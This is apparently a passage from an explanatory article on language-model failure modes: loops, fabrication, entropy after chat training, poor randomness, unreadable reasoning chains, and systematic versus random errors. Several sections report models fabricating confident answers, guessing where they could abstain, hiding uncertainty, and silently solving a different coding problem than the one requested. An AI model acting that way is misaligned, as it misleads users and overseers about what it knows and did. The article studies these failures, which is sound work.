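A model that is stopped from looping still lacks the missing facts. When the two larger models were allowed longer answers, they often wrote thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting one episode title, with remarks such as "I must be hallucinating". In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, training against loops removed the repetition from all 181 affected answers, but 113 of them still reached the length limit before finishing.

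### From repetition to fabrication

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition and fabrication as *fallback behaviours*, different responses to the same lack of knowledge. They used four sets of prompts.

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions with up to 15 well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings |
| BioGeneration | Biographies of 125 people and other subjects at five levels of popularity |
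| Qampari | 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia |
| FakeQampari | Questions from Qampari with an invented name in place of the real one |

The list prompts asked for more answers than the models could know. One began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. One prompt in FakeQampari asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who does not exist. Ivgi and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. They labelled each item as correct, fabricated or a repetition of an earlier item.

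The models were Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo, all from 2023 and 2024, along with versions tuned to follow instructions. Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also fabricated more. On the invented names, where no answer could be right, the share of fabricated answers rose from about 15 per cent in models with under a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones.

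Longer training had the same effect as greater size. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated facts early in its training, then repeated less and fabricated more as training continued. Instruction tuning also shifted most models from repetition to fabrication. Llama 3 70B was an exception because its tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject.

Ivgi and colleagues use the term *degenerate text* for output that falls between repetition and fabrication. It follows a repetitive pattern without being an exact copy, such as a series of web addresses that differ by one letter, or old facts in new wording. Stronger models shift from repetition to degenerate text and then to fabrication, none of which is word salad. A model needs little skill to copy a line that already fits the context, but to write a convincing false biography it must know what biographies contain.

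Within a single long answer, Pythia 12B typically listed correct items first, then fabricated ones, and finally repeated itself. Other models and datasets showed the same order far more consistently than expected by chance. Some of this follows from the set-up, since an item can only count as a repetition after its first appearance, and a model asked for 25 colours soon runs out of correct answers. But the models' biographies showed a similar decline. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length, which gave 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia articles. In the weaker models' biographies, this ratio fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

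With random sampling, Pythia 12B repeated itself less as the temperature rose, but it fabricated more and gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while random sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a different token almost half the time. A user who raises the temperature to stop a loop may get a list that looks better but contains more false items.

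When Ivgi and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to give only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models fabricated more. They also showed the base models three sample lists that ended when the facts ran out. Pythia and OLMo still fabricated many facts, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 often moved on to another topic. The researchers conclude that fallback behaviours are unavoidable in current models. This is a fair reading for models of that generation, but Llama 3's behaviour was already a hint that training could teach a model to stop.

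### Why a well-trained model fabricates

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". There are no such elves, so no true list can follow. An honest continuation would break off and admit ignorance, but people rarely write half a sentence and then retract it. A model that has learned how texts continue will therefore supply a plausible list of names, even though the prompt is as unfamiliar as any that LeCun had in mind.

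Their main argument applies even to ordinary prompts. It concerns facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the model is *calibrated* about facts, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability make up about the same share of real text. Such a model must fabricate at a rate close to the share of training facts that occur exactly once.

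The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once. Then about a fifth of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. To match the source, the model has to state birthdays for such people too, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

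*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, extends the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". For facts that follow no rule, the error rate is, with near certainty, at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration. With $s = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates and ten million examples, the limit is 15 per cent minus $\delta$.

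The result applies to base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Developers can likewise train a chat model to decline to answer, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. The paper lists unfamiliar prompts as one of several causes of error, along with mistakes in the training data and models that represent a task badly.

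The same paper explains why fabrication survives later training. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

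Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then scores on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $c$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so declining is better. The reward experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues supports the principle, since their models declined more often on unfamiliar questions once declining cost nothing.

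### Abstaining in newer models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of this kind, with difficult factual questions from several fields. Its main score penalizes wrong answers by subtracting their percentage from the percentage of right ones. When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The test's 2026 standings can be used to estimate how often leading models guessed.

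| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer. Fable 5.2, the newest of the three, gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 but declined no more often overall. It answered more questions correctly and guessed on a smaller share of the rest, though that share was still more than half.

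Small models can abstain too. In standings from shortly before the release of Fable 5.2, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. A low rate alone does not show that a model is good, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist, much as Ivgi and colleagues did with invented names. Gemma 3 fabricated an answer in 73.3 per cent of cases, Mistral in 33.9, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1 and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates differ too much for size to be the main cause. Differences in training are a more likely explanation. The models that fabricated less also declined more often when the concept was real, so part of their low fabrication rate comes from a general tendency to decline.

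The wording of the question also matters. On average, the models fabricated answers in 33.4 per cent of cases when asked what a non-existent concept means, and in 16.2 per cent when asked whether it exists. A question about meaning assumes that the concept exists and calls for a definition. The models evidently had some information that the concept was unknown but often did not use it.

Fabrication can be harder to spot in computer code. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests that no program could fulfil, some involving plausible but non-existent software. The two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, added a warning to only 4 per cent of their fabrications. Models that fabricated less tended to warn more often, but with so few models this could be chance. In 18 per cent of the fabrications about non-existent software, the code was real and ordinary, and only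 the name attached to it was made up. Some models solved a different problem from the one in the request without saying so. Two reasoning models from the company MiniMax used their whole output budget on reasoning and never gave an answer.

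## Why chat models rarely produce gibberish

Most of the word salad described so far came from base models, high temperatures or faulty software. People who use only chatbots rarely see it, because the training that turns a base model into a chat model makes unlikely words much less probable. It also removes variety that some tasks need.

### What later training does to the probabilities

Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect example conversations and train the base model to predict the assistant's replies, using log loss as before. The model still learns to predict text, but from a much narrower range. Many developers then train it further using people's judgements of which of two replies is better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these judgements into a score, called the reward, and trains the model to write replies that score highly.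 A simpler method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the model on the pairs of replies without a separate reward.

Log loss makes a model hedge, whereas a reward depends only on what the model itself writes. If reply $y$ earns the reward $r(y)$, the average reward is $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, which is highest when the best-scoring reply has all the probability. To limit this effect, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. The ideal result of the training is then

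$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, that gibberish scores one point less than the best reply, and that an unusual but good reply scores 0.3 points less. Relative to the best reply, training makes the gibberish 22,000 times less likely and the unusual reply 20 times less likely. Training can also promote a reply that the base model ranked low, such as an admission of ignorance, which truncation cannot do.

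Chat training and lower temperatures both reduce base models' excess entropy but also raise their log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares the two methods, using the chat versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 and the base models at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.

A similar temperature balanced entropy and log loss for models of every size. In the Qwen2.5 family, chat training changed the larger models more, and the largest ended up with too little entropy, which makes them overconfident. This pattern did not hold in every family, and developers trained their chat models in different ways, so size may not explain the difference.

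### Staying on predictable ground

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined how RLHF models keep long texts coherent. When models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 for RLHF models and well below 0.7 for base models. RLHF models also gave a non-negligible probability to far fewer tokens.

Even a small reduction in the tail's probability has a large effect on a long text. In the earlier example, the tail held 2 per cent of the probability, and a passage of 200 tokens had only a 2 per cent chance of containing no unfitting token. If the tail held 0.2 per cent, that chance would be 67 per cent, and at 0.02 per cent, 96 per cent.

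Li and colleagues then collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They used stricter truncation for the base models so that both kinds of model produced a similar variety of short phrases. The RLHF models' replies were still much more alike. On average, their most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 replies, and a quarter of the replies shared a sequence of 25 words, about the length of a sentence. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, an RLHF model wrote the same long phrases in the same order in nearly every reply, with varied text between them.

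Li and colleagues call these phrases *anchor spans* and suggest that they serve as an outline. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity, and it predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the RLHF version of Llama 2 7B than for the base version. That could reflect planning, but the classifier would also do better if the RLHF version's text were simply more predictable. Either way, a stock phrase returns the text to a context where the model's predictions are reliable, which should limit derailment.

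A model with low entropy per token can still produce a wide range of complete texts. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) drew 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task at a temperature of 1. The table gives the effective number of choices per token before and after chat training.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
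| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

The number fell in every case, often by 60 to 80 per cent. But for stories by Gemma, the total entropy of a reply rose from 692 to 892 nats, because the chat model wrote longer stories. The total hardly changed for Qwen and fell by nearly two thirds for Llama.

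Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the replies to a prompt differed in meaning. Entropy per token predicted these differences almost three times as strongly in chat models as in base models. So the randomness that remains after chat training seems to affect what a reply is about more than randomness in base models does. At average entropy, though, the chat models' replies varied less in meaning than the base models'.

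In this experiment, the base models' entropy tended to fall as their texts grew longer, whereas Cao and colleagues had seen it rise. The difference probably arose because Cheng and colleagues sampled only from the 100 most likely tokens, which excludes most of the rare tokens that could make a text incoherent.

### Bad at being random

Concentrated predictions are a disadvantage when a task needs unpredictable output. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They compared the base model with four chat versions, each in two sizes. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread, with 7 slightly more common. All the chat versions chose 7 far more often than other numbers, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time. The larger models did worse than the smaller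 ones.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the totals evened out, but the chat models avoided repeating a number. Their lists most often had no repeats, which happens in only about one in 650 truly random lists of ten numbers from this range. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, as random lists do.

West and Potts also had the models play games against a program that had access to their probabilities for each move and chose the best counter-move. In rock-paper-scissors, the large base model won 34 per cent of the rounds and lost 49 per cent, while Meta's chat version won 17 per cent and lost 67 per cent. In a hiding game where a perfectly random player would win about 85 per cent of the rounds, the base model won 76 per cent and the chat version 31 per cent. The chat models became especially predictable after a win or a tie. In a small poetry contest, human judges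 found the base models' poems the most original and the chat models' poems more pleasant than original.

A chat model can fail to choose randomly even when it can state the right odds. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so it was using the instruction only to find the more likely option. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30 per cent.

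Step-by-step instructions did not help. In one test, GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. It could produce a list of 20 answers in roughly the right proportions, but the order was almost the same in separate lists. The model was evidently composing each list to fit the percentages rather than drawing the 20 answers independently.

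To find out where the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They measured the *total variation distance* between the requested distribution $P$ and the answers $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance between a model's answers and the target distribution is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always answers A when the target is 70 per cent A. Averaged over five tasks, it was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training on computer code did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5, so additional training alone does not explain the rise.

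Only the base models' prompts included worked examples, which could have distorted the comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with identical prompts. As they added a larger fraction of the weight changes from chat training to a base model, the distance rose. The base models were also far from perfect, so chat training amplifies an existing weakness.

The problem affects researchers who use chat models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer real opinion questions as each of them. They repeated some combinations of person and question 50 times, and in 57 per cent of these the model gave the same answer every time. Across 100 questions, the distance between the model's answers and the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the percentages for the whole population in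 a single reply.

### When raising the temperature helps

Raising the temperature seems an obvious remedy, but chat models often have such large gaps between their top scores that it changes little. To make two options with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ come up in the ratio $p_1/p_2$, one needs the temperature

$$T = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\ln(p_1/p_2)}$$

In the task with A and B, GPT-4o's scores for the two answers were 14.75 nats apart. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, B would still come up only about once in 1,600 answers. Producing a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17. In another task, the two most likely of five options should have come up 40 and 30 per cent of the time, but their scores were more than 16 nats apart. Producing that 40 to 30 ratio would require a temperature of about 56.

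Such a temperature would restore the balance between those two options, but it would also make the model produce mostly unrelated tokens. Suppose 100,000 unrelated tokens each score 30 nats below the top option. At a temperature of 56, each would be more than half as likely as the top option, and fewer than one draw in 10,000 would produce any of the five permitted answers.

The temperature at which a chat model's text breaks down therefore depends on the gap in score between fitting and unfitting tokens. The next table assumes one fitting token and 100,000 unfitting ones that all share the same lower score. Together, the unfitting tokens reach half of the total probability when the temperature equals the gap divided by $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$.

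| Gap in nats | Unfitting share at T = 1 | At T = 1.5 | At T = 2 | Temperature where it reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 82% | 98% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 14% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.0001% | 0.6% | 27% | 2.2 |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.02% | 3% | 2.6 |

With a gap of 25 nats, a temperature of 1.5 seems to do almost no harm to a short answer, but a temperature of 2 makes the text unreadable. A wider gap therefore raises the temperature at which text breaks down but does not prevent the breakdown. In real text the gap varies from token to token, and a few narrow gaps are enough to spoil a long reply. This fits the earlier results in which some chat models lost accuracy or wrote nonsense at high temperatures.

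On the survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 brought GPT-4o's answers only slightly closer to the real results, from a distance of 0.48 to 0.46 on a sample of 13 questions. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question brought them much closer, from 0.46 to 0.36 on the full set. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

Newer chat models differ widely in how much their answers vary. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 attempts. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11 per cent of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers. Truly random draws would give about 87 different numbers in 200 attempts, so GPT-5.4 was still not random, but it was much closer than GPT-4o, which gave 42 in 78 per cent of its answers.

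### Unreadable reasoning before a clear answer

Reasoning models are an exception to the general tidiness of chat models. Developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. In a typical version of this method, a whole attempt earns a single number $A$, which is positive if the attempt did better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Training then changes the network's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

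$$A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

which makes every token $y_t$ of a successful attempt more likely, including any that contributed nothing. The reward is the same whether the reasoning is good English or a jumble.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read. Reasoning became less readable on harder questions, and tended to be less readable in larger models than in smaller ones trained the same way.

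At least part of this result came from a software fault. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the writer nostalgebraist reran the R1 test through a different hosting company. GPT-4o rated how unreadable each piece of reasoning was.

| R1 on 100 science questions, three attempts each | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average unreadability score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
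| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

In the rerun, the complete gibberish disappeared and the answers improved, which suggests that the original host was running a damaged copy of the model. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The judge had also given bad scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as a judge.

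OpenAI's models provide better evidence that the phenomenon is real. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes published reasoning that contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions". It lists six possible causes and the observations that could distinguish some of them.

One explanation for the odd words is that the model has developed a private shorthand that helps it solve problems. If so, removing them should greatly reduce its accuracy. Jose found that accuracy fell by 53 per cent when the reasoning was cut off once it became unreadable. But cutting it off also removed any readable reasoning that would have followed, and the faulty host may have affected the result. Jose also compared 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall link between readable reasoning and correct answers.

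Alternatively, the odd words may be accidental leftovers from training. If a model stumbles and repeats a word during a successful attempt, training with the formula above reinforces the repetition along with the good reasoning. Removing such words should then do little harm. Meta's paper on CWM, a model for computer code, describes this process. According to a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's article, gibberish at first became rarer during reinforcement learning, but could increase again "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced".

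The wording may also drift because nothing rewards the model for staying readable. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* favours this explanation for OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". An efficient language would hardly need to repeat a word several times in a row.

Drift and leftovers can both be present, and together they explain the repeated words better than a private shorthand does. The reason for mixed languages is less clear. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, and according to another quoted passage, this slightly lowered its performance. Switching languages may therefore have helped somewhat, although adding any goal can slightly reduce accuracy.

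Reasoning can be written in readable words and still be hard to follow. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, measure *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) separately from *coverage* (whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer). Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful the reasoning of 12 models was to weaker models. The reasoning of the best-performing models was among the least useful. A strong model may leave out steps that a weaker one needs, so this result is not evidence of gibberish.

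### Coping with unfamiliar input or hiding uncertainty

A chat model may reply fluently to a strange prompt because it has applied learned structure to the prompt, or because chat training has made its replies look confident without making it better informed.

The clearest evidence for hidden uncertainty is that chat models' confidence depends on who wrote the text. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models were extremely confident when continuing their own text but slightly less certain than base models when predicting human text. They also predicted human text less accurately than base models did, even when it came from the kind of conversations used to train chat models. So these models had learned to write text they could predict, without becoming better at predicting text in general.

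The survey experiment gives similar evidence. GPT-4o repeatedly gave one answer, even though its own estimate of the population's answers was spread over several options. A user who saw only the repeated answer would not know about that spread. The fabrications described in the previous section also read as smoothly as true statements.

There is also evidence that chat models can cope with some unfamiliar input. GPT-4 restored sentences with scrambled letters, which requires knowledge of spelling. With suitable fine-tuning, models in experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues learned to decline unfamiliar questions more often than familiar ones, so they must have had some internal sign of the difference. Reasoning models can also correct errors that ordinary chat models leave in place.

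Both readings are probably right, for different prompts. A reply's coherence depends largely on how well the model can predict its own sentences, while its correctness depends on what the model learned about the subject. None of these entropy studies varied how unfamiliar the prompts were, so they cannot show how often a model replies fluently despite a gap in its knowledge. Asking a model to list several possible answers with probabilities may reveal some of the hidden spread. Jang and colleagues showed that this works for survey opinions and simple random choices, but did not test it on factual questions.

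## Errors on unfamiliar and hard tasks: random or systematic

A model that writes clear prose can still get a task wrong. Over many runs of the same task, its wrong answers may vary, or it may repeat the same mistake. Varied answers would give the popular claim some support, because the content would be random even though the sentences were not. A repeated mistake suggests that the model is applying something it learned where it doesn't fit.

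### Letter puzzles outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each puzzle gives a string of letters and the rules to apply in order. One rule, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end. For "APPL" with F1 and then F2, the model has to write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

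The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller standard model got both the steps and the answer right.

| Test | Example of training puzzles | Example of test puzzles | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| New combination of known rules | The other three pairs of F1 and F2 | F2 then F2 | 0.01% |
| One known rule and one new | F1 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% |
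| Only new rules | F1 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0% |

Although accuracy fell from 100 per cent to almost nothing, the outputs were not gibberish. In the new combinations, changing about 13 per cent of the text would have made it correct. The individual errors also followed a pattern. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was tested on "HUSP" with F1 applied twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, then labelled the second step F2 and answered HFCU, which is the right answer for F1 followed by F2.

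Even the rare successes fit this explanation. For "ANAN", F1 and F2 both give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong rule gets the right answer by luck. The two rules give the same output for only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006 per cent, which rounds to the 0.01 per cent in the table.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on F1 followed by F2 and tested them on the reverse order. The models still applied F1 first, so every intermediate step was wrong, but every final answer was right because the order of these two rules doesn't affect the result. When the researchers replaced F1 with a rule that reverses the string, which made the order matter, the models got no answers right.

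Changes in length produced similar errors. A model trained on four-letter strings was asked to apply F1 and then F2 to "IGLLQ". The correct answer is TYYDV, but the model wrote TYYV, omitting the D and leaving four letters. Another model, trained to apply F1 twice, was asked to apply it once to "AABD". It applied F1 twice and ended up back at AABD.

Unfamiliar letters caused worse errors. A model trained only on puzzles with the letters A to M was given "NNNQ" and had to apply F2 and then F1. The correct intermediate result was NNQN, but the model wrote AACE, using letters from the familiar half of the alphabet. It then applied F1 to AACE correctly. The output closest to random came from a puzzle that lacked one of its usual rule markers. The correct answer was NNNG, but the model wrote NGNGY, which has an extra letter and no clear logic.

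Zhao and colleagues ran these tests at a temperature near zero, so repeated runs of one model could hardly have differed. They found similar results at temperatures up to 1. The errors count as systematic because the same wrong rule explains the answers to many different puzzles.

### Whether small models stand for large ones

These results may not apply to large language models, because the models tested here had learned only a few operations on letters. A large language model has also learned from text about ciphers, anagrams and instructions to repeat a step. When a prompt departs from one pattern, it may have other learned structure to use, as with the invented word "dravel" in the background section.

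Increasing the number of parameters to 3 billion does not answer this objection, because the larger networks still trained on the same narrow puzzles. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Both then solved the familiar puzzles perfectly, but on new combinations Llama got 8.5 per cent right and Qwen 0.01 per cent. Both scored at or near zero when the number of steps changed from two to one or three.

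This shows that a model can still fail despite what it learned in pretraining. But the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in a rigid format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), which may have taught the models to follow that format whatever the prompt contained. The test puzzles also gave only the labels F1 and F2, whereas a person would normally explain an unfamiliar task. Zhao and colleagues remark that large models not trained on the puzzles gave totally random answers, but they do not report how much those answers varied.

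They support their account with a general limit on the error. If $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test puzzles and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ the total variation distance between training and test data. The formula limits how bad the result can be and does not imply that it must be bad. If the two sets of data have nothing in common, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss that can occur. A model that generalised perfectly would satisfy it too.

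The models quickly learned to solve the new combination once examples of it made up about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. It could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed and lacked only an indication of how to combine it. The experiments are good evidence that a narrowly trained model continues the nearest pattern it was trained on, but much weaker evidence of how a general chatbot responds to an unusual request.

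### Separating bias from variance

To find out whether errors scatter, one has to give a model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with models that people were using in mid-2025. They divide the error into *bias*, the part that remains in the model's average answer, and *variance*, the part due to differences between runs. One of their versions of this division uses the Brier score, a squared distance between the answer and the truth:

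$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar{f} \rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar{f} \rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

For a multiple-choice question, $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. The list $f$ describes the model's answer in one run in the same way, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all runs. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

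$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly on a test with four options per question. Model 1 always gets the same six in ten questions right, and on each of the others it always picks the same wrong option. Model 2 has a 60 per cent chance of getting any question right, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

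| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bias² | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.59 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.73 |

These models would get the same score on an ordinary test. However, a user could nearly always get the right answer from Model 2 by asking several times and taking the most common answer, whereas asking Model 1 again would not change its answer.

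On this version of the measure, a model that picks one of four options at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5, because its bias and variance are both 0.75. A model gets the highest value, 1, only if its average answer is right. The exact numbers depend on the version. Hägele and colleagues mainly report one based on KL divergence, and they found the same general patterns with both.

Despite its name, the measure does not detect incoherent text. It is based only on the final result, so a run can end in a correct letter even if the reasoning before it is unreadable. A model that wrote identical gibberish in every run would have no variance. The answers in this study were nearly always usable. When Hägele and colleagues asked three commercial models to give a probability for each option, at most 1.8 per cent of the replies had the wrong format. The variation was in which option a model favoured.

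### Results by length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix faults in real software. They also included questions about how a model would act in situations relevant to AI safety, such as being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, both the example questions in the prompt and the random draws varied between runs, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt.

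On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempted repair passed. An agent that fails a test in every run adds to the bias, while one that passes it in half the runs adds to the variance.

In all these settings, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different answer to one question about being disconnected in almost every new run, though Hägele and colleagues picked that question because it was one of the most variable in the set.

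Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. On SWE-bench, the researchers found the same difference between attempts with many actions and those with few.

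Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning at length is therefore not harmful in itself. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for correcting errors, but they couldn't confirm this because the companies don't publish how these settings work.

Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. For Qwen3, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were broadly similar, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

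The share of error due to variance rose more clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to about 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks also ended up closer to the target. The networks always took their most likely token, so the variance came from different starting points.

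Averaging the answers from several runs reduced the variance, as theory predicts. With $E$ independent runs, the expected error is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

so ten runs would reduce Model 2's error from 0.80 to 0.27 and leave Model 1's at 0.80. Hägele and colleagues observed this fall in variance with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers to each question. An agent can seldom use the same remedy, since it cannot undo a sent email and try again.

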